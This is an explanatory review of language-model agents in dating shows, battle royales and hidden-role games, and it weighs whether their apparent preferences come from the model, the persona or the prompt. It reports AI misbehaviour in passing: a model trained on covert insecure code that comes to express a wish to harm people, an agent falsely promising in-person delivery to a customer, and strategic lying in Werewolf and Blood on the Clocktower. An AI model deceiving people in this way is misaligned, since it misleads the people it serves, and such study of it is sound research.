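# Language-model agents in social and competitive games: are their preferences and strategies real or products of the prompt?

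## How language models play social games, and what could explain their choices

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a vast amount of text to predict how a passage continues. Researchers and hobbyists now have these models play with and against one another. The models bargain over money, court each other on a dating show, run simulated towns, and play hidden-role games (also called social deduction games) such as Werewolf, Mafia and Blood on the Clocktower, in which a secret minority deceives the majority. People who watch these games often say that one model likes dependable partners, or that another turns on its allies near the end. Such a description might be true of the model itself, or the behavior might come only from the instructions someone wrote for it, a famous experiment that appeared in its training text, or the other players in that particular game.

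The player in these games is an LLM agent, which is a language model that a program calls repeatedly. On each call, the program gives the model rules, a history and a set of actions, then carries out whatever the model chooses. The program shapes the result as much as the model does.

### One turn of an agent

Suppose eight agents play ten rounds of an invented pairing game. In each round, every agent names one partner, and two agents who name each other score a point. One agent plays a character called Nora. In round four it can choose Daniel, who has kept every arrangement, or Felix, who has broken two. The agent picks Daniel and writes that it values steadiness.

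Before the model wrote any of this, the program assembled one long text. The text begins with the system prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives before the interaction starts. Here the system prompt contains the rules, the answer format, and a persona, which is a character, role or biography that the designer assigns to the agent. This agent's persona is Nora, a nurse who moved house nine times as a child. The visible history comes next and contains whatever the rules let Nora see of earlier rounds. It is followed by the private notes, which the agent wrote in earlier turns and nobody else reads. In a set-up like this, the model has no other memory of the game, so it can't take round two into account if the text leaves that round out.

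The model writes its reply, and the program parses it, usually by searching for a name in a fixed place. If the reply names nobody, the program prompts the model again or falls back on a default chosen by the programmer, perhaps the first candidate on the list. That default alone can produce an apparent preference. The program then updates the scores and the history and moves on to the next agent.

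Only the parsed name affects the score. The remark about steadiness is a stated preference, which is what an agent says it wants. A revealed preference is what an agent's choices between real options imply it wants. To find one, an observer would need to watch many rounds in which the agent could pick either a steady or an unsteady partner, and count how often it picked each.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, a study of models playing characters from stories, write this loop as a formula. At step $t$ the acting character has a persona $c$ and faces a history $h_t$. The model $M$ gives each possible action $a_t$ a probability $\pi_M(a_t \mid c, h_t)$. Everything outside the acting model, which they call the world $W$, then turns the action into the next history with probability $Q_W(h_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$. The probability of a whole game is the product over its steps:

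$$P = \prod_t \pi_M(a_t \mid c, h_t)\, Q_W(h_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

The persona and the model enter through the same term, $\pi_M$, so a researcher cannot separate their effects using a game transcript alone, however long it is. Separating them requires changing one while holding the other fixed.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A model's direct output is a list of probabilities for the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete. Suppose the next token is the name of the chosen partner, and the model gives Daniel a probability of 0.7 and Felix 0.3. About three in ten runs of the same prompt will then choose Felix, and any two runs will give different names with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. If an experimenter rewords the prompt once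 and the choice changes, that is therefore weak evidence that the wording caused the change.

A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities by raising each one to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. At $T = 0.5$, Daniel's share rises from 0.70 to about 0.84, and as $T$ approaches zero the model should pick the most likely token every time. But *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa et al., 2025), a critique of research on groups of language models, points out that many models give varying outputs even at temperature zero. Experiments therefore need a resampled control, a rerun with nothing changed, to measure how much behaviour varies by chance.

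The order of the reply also matters. If the model has to give its reason first, it has already written "steadiness" by the time it names someone, and that word makes Daniel a more likely choice. If it gives the name first, it writes the reason to fit a choice it has already made, so it is doubtful that the reason explains the choice.

The 0.7 comes partly from Nora's biography and the history, and partly from training, which has two stages. Pre-training on general text yields a base model that can continue a sermon or a chat-room quarrel equally well. In post-training, developers adjust the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant, rewarding the replies they prefer. Developers make different choices at this stage, so their models have different default characters. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, note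 that a default character is especially likely after this kind of fine-tuning. La Malfa and colleagues observe that developers mostly train models in isolation to answer users' requests, not to deal with other models, so the agent playing Nora brings an assistant's manners to a pairing game.

### Four explanations

The simplest explanation for the choice is that the model has a disposition, a tendency that persists when the wording, persona, partners and setting change. If so, the preference for steady partners would also appear with a different biography, different partners and a different kind of game.

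Role play is output that fits the character or story the prompt suggests. For example, a model playing a nurse who moved nine times as a child may say it wants a steady partner because that suits the character. Role play here also includes plain obedience. The rules reward pairs who name each other, so a model following them would choose a partner who keeps arrangements, since that is more likely to earn points. Designers often build in the result deliberately. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) uses a game in which two players each decide whether to share a pot or try to take it all. The study's designers wrote each persona into the system prompt and grouped some as self-interested, with suspicion or strategic self-interest as a stable trait. If one of those agents steals, it is acting on the character's trait, which the model itself may or may not have.

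A model may also choose as it does because it recognises from the prompt which known experiment or theory it has been placed in. For example, a game in which players pair up and earn points may resemble a textbook study where people favoured reliable partners, and the model may reproduce that result. Researchers call it data leakage when the output repeats results from the training text instead of showing behaviour that the situation produced. Tests on published simulations have shown that models do recognise experiments.

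The last possible explanation is interaction within the group. An agent may have had no preference for Daniel at the start, but two others praised him in round one, the praise entered everyone's history, and by round four the whole table wanted him. A group-level pattern like this is called emergent if it arises from local interactions and no agent was told to produce it. La Malfa and colleagues complain that papers on groups of models often claim emergence but seldom measure it, describing something striking instead of testing for it. Keeling and Street argue that even in a two-party conversation, the character arises between the parties as each models the other. If so, Nora's character may change when she has a new partner.

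These explanations differ in what should happen when an experimenter changes one thing at a time.

| Explanation | New wording | New persona | New partners | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition | Agent still picks the steadier partner | Still does, though perhaps less often | Choice follows steadiness, whoever has it | Choice may change |
| Role play or obedience | Choice holds if character and rules stay the same | Choice changes to suit the new character | Choice follows what the character would like | Little change, if the new model can play the part |
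| Recognition | Choice holds until the wording disguises the scenario | Little change | Choice follows the published result, even where it fits badly | Same choice in models that met the same source |
| Group interaction | Little change on average | Depends on how the group reacts | Pattern changes, or vanishes when the agent chooses alone | Pattern depends on the mix of models |

Changing the wording is the easiest of these tests to run. A prompt artefact is a pattern that disappears or reverses when an experimenter changes an instruction or cue irrelevant to the claim being tested. If an agent picks Daniel when the program lists him before Felix, but reliably switches to Felix when the list is reversed, steadiness had little influence on its choice. Which changes are irrelevant depends on the claim. Nora's childhood is irrelevant to the claim that *this model* values steadiness, so a reversal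 under a new biography would refute that claim, though it would support the claim that the model plays its parts faithfully.

In real data, these explanations are mixed together. Zhang and colleagues took forty stories and scripts, stopped each one partway through, and had six models play the characters from that point. They chose texts that none of the models could continue or identify, so recognition of the source should have had little effect. At each of 3,846 decisions, they also ran the model with the character's personality removed, leaving only the name, location and factual memories. A judge model then rated both actions on a five-step scale from yielding to crossing a line by force, theft, deception or similar means.

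For the 2,824 decisions by characters whose personas stayed recoverable in interviews, the actions fitted the persona 80 to 86 per cent of the time, depending on the model. However, at about three decisions in four, the action the model chose without the persona already fitted it, and the persona visibly changed a fitting action at only 7 to 18 per cent of decisions. The scale is coarse, so smaller changes within a step were not counted. Even so, an action that fits the character is weak evidence that the character produced it.

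Zhang and colleagues treat the probability of an action as proportional to the product of two weights, one for how strongly the persona favours the action and one for the model's own tendency to produce it. With invented numbers for Nora, suppose the model alone favours Daniel over Felix by 0.6 to 0.4, and her biography favours him by 0.8 to 0.2. The products are 0.48 and 0.08, so Daniel's share is 0.48/0.56, or 0.86. If the same model is given a thrill-seeker's biography that favours Felix by 0.8 to 0.2, the products become 0.12 and 0.32, and Daniel's share drops to 0.27. Both the model's tendency and the persona affect the choice, but a single pick of Daniel isn't enough to identify either effect.

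In *ANIMASK*, when the persona and the model's default diverged, the model was usually the more cautious. One character's persona put her own supremacy above any moral restraint. She affirmed this in every interview but backed down at a moment that called for force, as did the model without her persona. Across the six models, only seven of 240 replays ended with a goal achieved, whereas 39 of the 40 human authors had resolved their central tension. The last column of the table should therefore be read with care, because similar training can give several models the same disposition, and agreement between them doesn't prove role play or recognition. Some of the flatness across replays may also come from GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the surrounding world in all of them. Comparing individual decisions gives stronger evidence because it holds that world fixed.

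A second drawback of swapping the model is that it changes ability along with character. The case study in *PersonaArena* (2026) had two models play the same woman in the same scene, a family gathering where a former love interest brings up the past. GPT-5.1 answered with metaphor and a specific piece of unfinished business. Qwen3-1.7B, a far smaller model, asked a generic question about itself. It would be a mistake to call this a difference in romantic temperament, because the models also differ in ability.

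### The role-play account

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) uses role play as a general account of how conversational systems behave. It starts from the base model, which only continues a text plausibly. To make the model converse, a developer puts a kind of script before the user's words, made up of a short description of a character, some sample lines, and a cue. The most plausible continuation is what someone fitting that description would write next, so the system plays the part. As the conversation grows, newer text adds to the description or overwrites it, and the part shifts. In this way, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot drew out threats and declarations of love in early 2023. The training text is full of stock characters and plots, including the love triangle, so a suitable prompt will produce a rejected lover, and a dating game supplies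 many such prompts.

Shanahan and colleagues compare a language model to an improviser rather than an actor who has studied a part. More exactly, they describe it as a simulator that keeps many possible characters open and narrows them as the text goes on. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks the model to think of an object, questions it, gives up, and asks for the answer. The model names an object that fits all its replies. If the user regenerates that last message, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well, because it had not chosen one at the start.

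The same may be true of Nora. The system may not have ranked Daniel above Felix before round four, and a regenerated reply might choose Felix and praise his spontaneity. Private notes change this. Shanahan and colleagues remark in a footnote that an agent with a hidden monologue could record its object there. Similarly, an agent that noted "stay with Daniel" in round two has a commitment of sorts, but that commitment is in the notes, where an experimenter can delete it.

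On this account, the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own and is "role-play all the way down." A model deceives by playing a deceptive character, which leaves traces in its behaviour. Regenerated answers vary widely when a model is making things up, but hardly vary when it plays a sincere character who is wrong. A deceptive character may also repeat itself, but its story changes with what the listener knows. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a dishonest car dealer who lies about age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. Someone could detect the lies by playing both buyers in turn.

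They limited the account to base models and said it was unclear how well the metaphor holds after fine-tuning, which might blur the line between the simulator and its characters. This reservation is important because most of the assistants that people now put into social games have been fine-tuned.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pre-training teaches a model many characters and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. A model trained to slip insecure code into answers to simple requests can come to express a wish to harm people, apparently because a character with that wish is the sort who would sabotage code. If the training prompts include an open request for insecure code, this wider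 effect disappears, because writing bad code on request is not a sign of malice.

This gives the default character a place in the role-play account, but Marks and colleagues are unsure that the account covers everything. In one experiment, they wrote a message in the *user's* voice announcing a coin flip and let the model finish the sentence. Heads meant Claude would get a task it tends to favour, and tails meant a harmful one it tends to avoid. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with heads 88 per cent of the time and tails 1 per cent. The lean towards the preferred task persisted across fifty variants, including ones that swapped heads and tails, while the base model typically stayed near even odds. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the model as a whole has acquired preferences or the Assistant's traits carry over into everything it writes. Either way, a preference created in post-training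 persisted when the model wrote as the user, which the strictest version of the role-play account would not predict.

### A character that is never dropped

One reply to the role-play account is that if a model plays the same character under every prompt, then for anyone trying to predict it, the character is a disposition, and the word "play" adds nothing. The philosopher David Chalmers defends a version of this reply. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes the systems people talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. According to *Mask or Mind?*, a survey of role-play theories by Berger and Dung (2026), a system has a quasi-desire if crediting it with the desire helps to explain and predict what it does, whatever is going on inside. Berger and Dung report that, on Chalmers's view, a model that never drops a character realises that character.

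Jack Lindsey, one of the three Anthropic researchers, questioned this in an exchange quoted in the essay *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*. He asked what makes the Assistant different from John F. Kennedy, since a model can also fill in Kennedy's lines in a transcript, and it would be odd to say that it realises Kennedy. The essay answers that a Kennedy character cannot sign a cheque or telephone his wife, whereas the Assistant does interact with users and Python interpreters, and training that involves such feedback should favour a self-description that fits. This is plausible for an assistant at work, but it carries less weight in a simulated game, where the program responds as if the character's situation were real. Nothing in the game will give Nora evidence that her hospital exists only in the prompt.

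For prediction, the objection seems right, because a disposition is defined by whether a tendency persists, whatever mechanism produces it. How many changes the character survives is an empirical question, and "every prompt" is a far stronger condition than it sounds. Berger and Dung cite work by Lu and colleagues, who tracked the Assistant character in models' internal activity. It persisted through coding and writing tasks but tended to drift in conversations with emotional or philosophical reflection. Courtship and betrayal are closer to the second kind of conversation, so the default character may be much less reliable in games that involve them than in office tasks.

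Berger and Dung admit that it is hard, even in principle, to tell whether a model is pursuing its own goals or playing a character. A good role player behaves like the character by definition, and role-play theories are loose enough to fit most results after the fact. They propose testing what the behaviour responds to. Behaviour that comes from a model's own goals should respond mainly to incentives, and behaviour that comes from a simulated character should respond mainly to information about the character. In the pairing game, one could raise the penalty for a broken arrangement from zero to five points and leave the biography alone, then restore the scoring and rewrite the biography. If the picks change with the biography and barely change with the points, that would support the role-play explanation. The reverse result would be less decisive, since the model might be playing a character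 who cares about points.

### Stability, human likeness and experience

Reports from these games tend to treat three claims as one: that a pattern is stable, that it resembles human behaviour, and that the model feels something. Any of these can be true without the others. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, turned whatever its users typed into further questions. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, points out that ELIZA could be said, by Chalmers's standard, to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. That preference would be very stable, but few people would say the program was curious.

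Human likeness arises easily in a system trained on human writing. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a short version of the argument by Marks and colleagues, presents it as the default result of training, not something developers must work to instil. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model that, while running a vending-machine business, falsely told a customer it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. An agent's statement that it values steadiness in a partner is likewise among the most ordinary things a person could write on the subject, so it is much better evidence about the training text than about how the agent will choose next time.

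Even philosophers who take these characters seriously avoid claiming that they have experiences. Keeling and Street defend the view that characters have beliefs and desires, on the ground that assuming so is the efficient way to predict a conversation, but they stay neutral on whether a character is conscious. Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as conscious exotica*, asks whether it could ever make sense to speak of consciousness in systems whose behavior may be "merely" role play. Games and reruns bear on the first claim, stability. If the agent picked the steadier partner in a thousand rounds, across a hundred biographies, that would be strong evidence of a disposition but would leave open whether the agent felt anything.

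## Dating shows and other public exhibitions

In 2026 NetMind, a company building a platform where AI agents compete and socialise, put seven language models through a ten-round dating show. The season ended with three couples and one model whose choice was not returned. The first part of NetMind's recap, *OpenAI & Anthropic's CEOs Wouldn't Hold Hands*, attributes a type of ideal partner to each model and explains how each couple fell in love.

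### One season, ten rounds

The contestants were GPT-5.4 (called ChatGPT in the recap), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V3.1, GLM-5 and MiniMax-M2.5. They played under aliases, through an agent program called OpenClaw and the messaging service Telegram. The system prompt forbade them from revealing that they were AIs, and nobody told them that the other six contestants were also AIs.

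In round one, each model wrote an anonymous introduction card describing its attraction style, preferred pace and deal-breakers. In round two, the models read the cards and each picked a favourite. After a group chat, each could publicly invite one contestant on a date and accept one invitation, and the dates took up round five. Each model then sent one anonymous text, and the company revealed how many texts each contestant had received. A second group chat followed. In round nine, each model asked one other for a long private talk, and in round ten each named the person it most wanted to continue with. Throughout the season, the models also scored every other contestant from 0 to 10 on private cards.

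NetMind's *LLM Dating Show*, the third part of the recap, traces these choices model by model. Each of the seven anonymous texts went to the person its sender named in the finale, so the last column shows both the text's recipient and the finale choice.

| Model | First-impression pick | Invitation | Dates | Text and final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Qwen | Claude | Claude, MiniMax | Claude |
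| Claude | GLM | DeepSeek | ChatGPT, DeepSeek | ChatGPT |
| Gemini | Qwen | Qwen | Qwen | Qwen |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Gemini |
| DeepSeek | GLM | GLM | Claude, GLM | GLM |
| GLM | DeepSeek | ChatGPT | DeepSeek | DeepSeek |
| MiniMax | DeepSeek | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | ChatGPT |

The invitations follow the recap's headings. Its running text gives Qwen and DeepSeek a second invitation each, which would break the company's own rule.

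ChatGPT and Claude became a couple after a date on which ChatGPT said it preferred an imperfect first step to one that waited for the ideal moment. Claude repeated the line in its anonymous text and wrote that it had changed how Claude thought about waiting. Gemini and Qwen, the two least popular contestants by total score, had both wanted fast, lively exchanges and found them with each other. MiniMax invited and texted ChatGPT, asked it for the private talk and named it in the finale, but ChatGPT chose Claude each time. According to the recap's heading, MiniMax only ever wanted ChatGPT, but MiniMax's first-impression pick was DeepSeek.

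DeepSeek picked GLM from the cards and texted GLM after their date, but in round nine it asked Claude for the private talk. Claude declined, DeepSeek talked to GLM instead, and a round later it chose GLM. In an interview after the show, DeepSeek described its final choice as "risk management, dressed up as a change of heart" and said it had still been more attracted to Claude.

### The company's case

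NetMind reasonably points out that a model asked what it finds attractive will list traits such as warmth, curiosity and a sense of humour. These traits describe every model, so the answer doesn't distinguish one from another. On the show, a model had to choose one candidate over the others after talking to them. The company argues that such choices are closer to revealed preferences than to stated ones.

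It also argues that the models were not the people-pleasers many expect. People-pleasers would have raised everyone's scores together, but the scores started close together and then spread apart. The models also challenged their partners. GLM asked DeepSeek whether it was testing a foundation or was just too cautious to step on any ground. Claude said its date with DeepSeek had been intellectually alive but could have happened between any two people who think well. Most contestants said they had put attraction ahead of safety. When the interviewers asked how much the wish to avoid ending up single had counted, ChatGPT rated it 5 out of 100, Claude 7, Gemini 0 and Qwen 5.

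Observing a model's choices is better than asking about its preferences, but it takes many choices to reveal a preference, and each model went through the season only once. The spread in the scores is also weaker evidence of preference than it looks. The cards were private, so a low score could not offend the contestant who received it. Only the organisers read the scores, and they wanted the models to discriminate between contestants. Their prompts had asked for deal-breakers in round one and a single pick in round after round. A model that was only responding to what the organisers wanted would also have given varied scores.

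The company also counted themes in the private cards. The share of cards that referred to what contestants had said about themselves fell from 85 per cent in the first three rounds to 42 per cent in the last four, while the share that mentioned risk and safety rose from 5 to 40 per cent. NetMind interprets this as human-like development, but a model that wrote about the newest material in its prompt would show the same trend. In the early rounds the models had little to read except the introductions, and the prospect of ending up alone became pressing only near the finale.

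### How surprising are three couples?

If each contestant named one of the other six at random, any two would name each other with probability 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36. Seven players make 21 possible pairs, so the expected number of couples would be 21/36, or about 0.58.

Three couples are much less likely. There are

$$\frac{7!}{2^3 \times 3!} = 105$$

ways to divide seven players into three pairs with one left over. For any one of these arrangements to occur, six players must each make one particular choice, which has probability $(1/6)^6 = 1/46{,}656$. The seventh can name anyone. Seven players can't form more than three couples, so no two of the 105 arrangements can happen together and their probabilities simply add up. The total is 105/46,656, about 0.2 per cent, or one season in 444.

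This rules out blind choice, an explanation hardly anyone would have proposed. The contestants could see and return one another's interest. Invitations were public, the company announced how many texts each player had received, and MiniMax made its final declaration after hearing ChatGPT's.

The table allows a fairer comparison. Every final choice went to someone the model had dated in round five. Gemini, Qwen, GLM and MiniMax had each dated one person, and ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek had each dated two. If every model chose at random among its dates, only the last three would have a choice to make, and there would be eight equally likely results. Four of those eight contain three couples. Given these dates, three couples would therefore form half the time even if preference played no part in the final choice, compared with once in 444 seasons if each model chose at random from all the other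 models.

The choices in the earlier rounds don't look like stable preferences either, though preference may still have shaped the invitations that led to the dates. The first-impression picks contained two mutual pairs, DeepSeek with GLM and ChatGPT with Qwen, but the invitations contained none. ChatGPT invited Claude, Claude invited DeepSeek, DeepSeek invited GLM, and GLM invited ChatGPT. Only three of the seven first picks matched the final choice, compared with an average of a little over one if the picks were random.

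The match between ChatGPT and Claude, which gave the recap its headline, is a single observation. It might reflect a lasting affinity between the two models, or it might depend on one good line about imperfect first steps that ChatGPT might not produce again. The obvious next step is a resampled control, and establishing a preference for one partner would take many resampled seasons.

### What the set-up supplied

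The introduction cards probably influenced the models' choices more than the recap suggests. When the models explained their first picks, they mostly matched phrases on another card to phrases on their own. Gemini, whose card emphasized energy and freshness, liked the card with the phrase "banter that crackles." Each model had in effect written itself a persona in a single sample, and then had reason to stay consistent with that persona for nine rounds. In another sample, Gemini might have written a card about patience instead.

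ChatGPT and GLM also came close to choosing themselves. Each noticed that one card matched how it would describe attraction, suspected that the card was its own, and chose the next most attractive one. The models may have been partly selecting text that resembled their own. If so, their taste for "precision" or "momentum" is a preference for a familiar style of writing.

In *Congratulations, you're on a dating show with the other models*, a debate hosted by Opper, another AI company, six models had to pick one model to ask on a date. The question added that, for fun, they could pick another instance of themselves, and all six did. One of them was DeepSeek V3.1, which had wavered between Claude and GLM on NetMind's show. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, four models had to marry and were told to make sure that every marriage was mutual. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 both abandoned their first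 choice, Claude, because too many others had picked it. Gemini switched to Grok and GPT switched to Gemini, so no couple formed. Each debate was run only once, but a sentence or two in the question was enough to make every model pick itself in the first and to make models openly plan around each other's choices in the second.

NetMind's show instructed the models not to reveal that they were AIs because, according to NetMind, a model that knows it is talking to another model starts evaluating it and stops engaging. If that is right, the models showed the preferences of a model that has reason to think it is courting a human, or is playing a human itself. DeepSeek calls GLM "her" on its private card. The same models might choose differently if they knew they were talking to other models.

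The players' aliases may also have revealed which models they were. In the messages and cards that NetMind quotes, the players appear as Ch, Cl, Ge, Qw, Ds and Gl, which abbreviate the models' names. If the models saw those labels during play, the aliases did little to prevent the brand impressions that the company wanted to exclude.

The wording of the prompts matters here because OpenClaw supplies more than the rules of the game. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that the program inserts a set of plain text files into the system prompt each time it wakes an agent, and that the agent can edit those files. A line about personality in one of them would affect every later choice. The third part of NetMind's recap still lists a technical breakdown, with source files, as forthcoming.

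The finale required every model to name someone, so the seven declarations of love are not evidence that the models were attached to anyone. NetMind replies that the couples had already converged, because the members of all three pairs had scored each other 9 out of 10. But the six matching scores could equally reflect a habit, shared by different models, of giving a favourite a 9.

Formatting errors may explain part of MiniMax's story. In several rounds, MiniMax made errors in JSON, the structured format the program needed to read its cards, and the scores it gave in the final rounds never reached the analysis. NetMind treats MiniMax's failure to name a second choice as a sign of devotion and its one-sentence declaration as part of its tragedy, but a model that has trouble with the format might also leave a slot empty or write very little. The missing scores affect the popularity ranking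 too, because in those rounds MiniMax had six ratings and the other six contestants had five each.

The reported motives come mostly from interviews after the season, when a model could build a plausible story from the record in front of it. Such self-explanations are often unreliable. DeepSeek's account has some independent support, because it did ask Claude first in round nine. Gemini's statement that fear of being alone played no part has no such support, because Gemini never had to choose between a safe partner and one it preferred.

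### A dating app with 760 borrowed biographies

*Swipe Left, or Right?* (Li, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, used one model, GPT-4o, to play 760 characters taken from real profiles on the dating site OkCupid, whereas NetMind let seven models each invent their own character. The profiles included age, income, education, religion and self-descriptions, and the system prompt told each agent to decide entirely from its assigned profile. The agents made more than 80,000 simulated dating decisions.

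Models that judge one candidate at a time tend to accept everybody, so each agent saw a batch of profiles and had to choose one or reject them all. The program shuffled each batch because models sometimes favour an item for its place in a list.

Li measured popularity with points. Every agent started at 1400, a mutual choice gave both sides 10 points, and a one-sided choice moved 5 points from the chooser to the chosen. Education was the strongest predictor of a high score. In one regression, a middle or high level of education was associated with about 121 more points. Income mattered more for men and age more for women, which resembles what studies of human daters have found. But the regressions explained only about 8 per cent of the variation in scores among profiles held back for testing. Much of the rest may have come from the self-descriptions, which the agents often mentioned when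 explaining their choices.

Women finished with an average of 1467 points and men with 1353. Li takes this as a sign that the model had absorbed different standards for the two sexes, but having more men than women would also raise women's scores relative to men's. If every agent makes one choice per round, each of the 330 women receives an average of 1.3 choices from the 430 men, while each man receives only 0.77 from the women. Since a one-sided choice moves points to the chosen agent, women would gain and men would lose even if everyone chose at random. Agents could reject a batch, so the effect may have been smaller in practice, but the gap is poor evidence of bias. Li lists the unequal numbers as a limitation.

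As a check, Li included 20 agents whose profiles identified them as gay and who should therefore have turned down everyone in a simulation that offered only the opposite sex. Their scores stayed near the starting point, averaging 1423 with about a quarter of the main group's spread, which suggests that the agents followed their profiles. Because the same GPT-4o accepts women when its profile describes a straight man and declines them when it describes a gay man, the study measures preference under a persona rather than what GPT-4o itself likes.

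A pattern that holds across hundreds of biographies is more likely to come from the model itself, and the preference for educated partners might be one. But GPT-4o may instead be reproducing a familiar finding about human dating from its training text. Li also did not vary education on its own, so educated people may write profiles that the model favors for other reasons. Li recommends changing one attribute while holding the rest of the profile constant, and repeating the work with other models.

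### Thirty battle royales

*A Robot is Sprinting Towards You* (Liang, 2026) describes 30 battle royale games staged by OpenRouter, a company that sells access to hundreds of models through one service. In each game, players scattered over a map collect weapons and fight until one remains, while a shrinking safe zone pushes them together. Eleven models played, and they knew one another only by letters. Every game used the same map with different starting positions. On each turn, a model reasoned about its situation, called a tool to move or shoot, and could send messages to the others.

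Grok 4.1 Fast won 13 of the 30 games. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came next with five, three models won none, and one game was a draw. If the eleven models had been evenly matched and the games independent, each would have won 2.7 games on average, and the chance of any model reaching 13 would be below one in 100,000. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for Grok's lead, though it could explain a couple from a single dating season. Claude's five wins are less remarkable, because if the other ten models had been equally likely to win each of the 16 games that Grok did not win or draw, at least one would have reached five about one time in six.

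Repeated games also help show whether a style of play is a disposition. Claude asked for truces more than any other model. In game 8 it proposed teaming up four times in the first 50 turns and told everyone where a sniper was, but nobody answered. In game 22 it told an opponent that it was "nothing personal" and then didn't shoot. Grok worked out within a few matches that it could ram opponents with a car and kept doing so. These habits recurred from different starting positions, so they are better candidates for dispositions than anything in NetMind's season.

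Liang attributes the contrast to an "alignment tax", the performance a model loses because its developers trained it to be careful and helpful. Liang cites the eight games in which the closing zone killed Claude, and the seven in which Claude killed nobody, as evidence that a cooperative instinct lost Claude points. But the zone killed Grok 15 times, more than any other player. Claude was also second in wins and fourth in kills, well ahead of several models that didn't ask for truces. Its requests for truces may well come from its training, but the games don't show that they made it lose. To show that, someone would have to compare versions of one model with different training, or run the same Claude model with messages switched off.

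The scoring also affects which model looks strongest. GPT-5.4 killed 38 opponents to Grok's 30 but won only two games. It would have ranked first by kills, and readers might then have concluded that it was the ruthless one.

However, the thirty games are closer to one long season than to thirty independent trials, because each model could edit two files between matches. One held a persona, which the program added to every prompt in the next match, and the other held notes, which the program loaded at the start. Both were empty before the first game. Grok named itself ZoneReaper and wrote its tactics and winning record into its persona, so every later prompt described it as a successful predator. An accident in an early game could thus determine a model's style for the next twenty, much as a dating contestant's first card determined what it looked for. The one-in-100,000 figure above therefore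 overstates the strength of the evidence for Grok's advantage.

Claude's files make its case a little stronger. It called itself ZoneDrifter, "a survivor who learned to bite," and filled its notes with criticism of its own paralysis in early games. Yet in game 27 it still announced that it was unarmed and asked whether anyone had loot to spare. Because this habit contradicts the persona Claude wrote for itself, it is less likely to be a product of that persona.

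Both exhibitions also promoted a company's products. NetMind's show was an early prototype of Agent Eden, a dating format on the company's Agent Arena platform, and the recap closes with a description of both. Liang, who works in developer relations at OpenRouter, ranks the models by cost per win, from 97 cents for Grok to $26.78 for Claude. Such comparisons send customers to a service for switching between models. An earlier version of Liang's post discusses OpenRouter's automatic routers and announces a public benchmark based on the game. It also calls 30 games "the floor of what's useful." The promotion doesn't make the results false, but a company looking for publicity has more reason to tell a good story about one season than to pay for dozens of repeat runs.

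OpenRouter has published the models' persona and note files, so part of the follow-up would be easy to set up. Someone could wipe the files and replay the thirty games several times, or give Claude ZoneReaper's file and count how often Claude still asks for a truce.

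## Hidden-role games: tournaments, replays and retraining

In Werewolf, players are given secret roles. In one version for seven players, two are werewolves, who know each other, and five are villagers, who know only their own roles. Every night the werewolves choose someone to kill, one villager, the seer, learns which side one player is on, and another, the guard, protects one player. Every day the survivors talk and then vote on whom to execute. The village wins when both werewolves are dead, and the werewolves win once they make up at least half of the survivors. Mafia is the same game with gangsters instead of werewolves.

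A werewolf that truthfully reveals its role will be executed by the village, so an agent in that role has to deceive the others to follow its instructions. Designers often spell this out. In one experiment, *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models the identity of a wolf "instructed to avoid suspicion." In the Werewolf program behind *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents choose what to say from a fixed list of speech acts that includes "claim a role (may be false)." *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a report on a Kaggle competition platform, describes a standing instruction to put the team's victory above the player's own survival, so a werewolf that dies for its partner there is following instructions.

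Hidden-role games require some players to lie, so lying in them is not evidence that a model prefers deceit. An agent that refused to lie and lost as a result would reveal more about its preferences, because the prompt doesn't ask for that. The instructions also leave some choices open. A werewolf can invent facts or cast doubt on innocent players, give up an ally early or never, and change its approach against a new opponent or keep it. A consistent pattern in one of these choices might come from the model rather than the prompt.

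### A conspiracy in Blood on the Clocktower

Blood on the Clocktower is a more elaborate relative of Werewolf in which each role has its own power. The evil team consists of a Demon, who kills at night, and its minions. The good team wins by executing the Demon. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel spent about $20,000 having language models play the game against each other for *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (2026). The rankings come from 386 games in which copies of one model made up the whole good team and copies of another made up the whole evil team.

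In one game, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played evil against Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon, whose name in the game was Harper, claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that learns who the evil players might be. One of the minions, Alex, was the Baron, whose power helps the evil team whether the Baron is alive or dead. Alex privately suggested that Harper accuse Alex. "I'm expendable," the minion wrote, especially if an Undertaker could see that Alex was the Baron and so support Harper's story. (The Undertaker is a good player who learns the true role of someone the group has executed.)

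Harper made the accusation, and the good team executed Alex. The real Undertaker then truthfully announced that Alex had been the Baron. It looked to the good players as if Harper had used an Investigator's power to catch an evil player. Harper became the most trusted player and kept killing at night until evil won.

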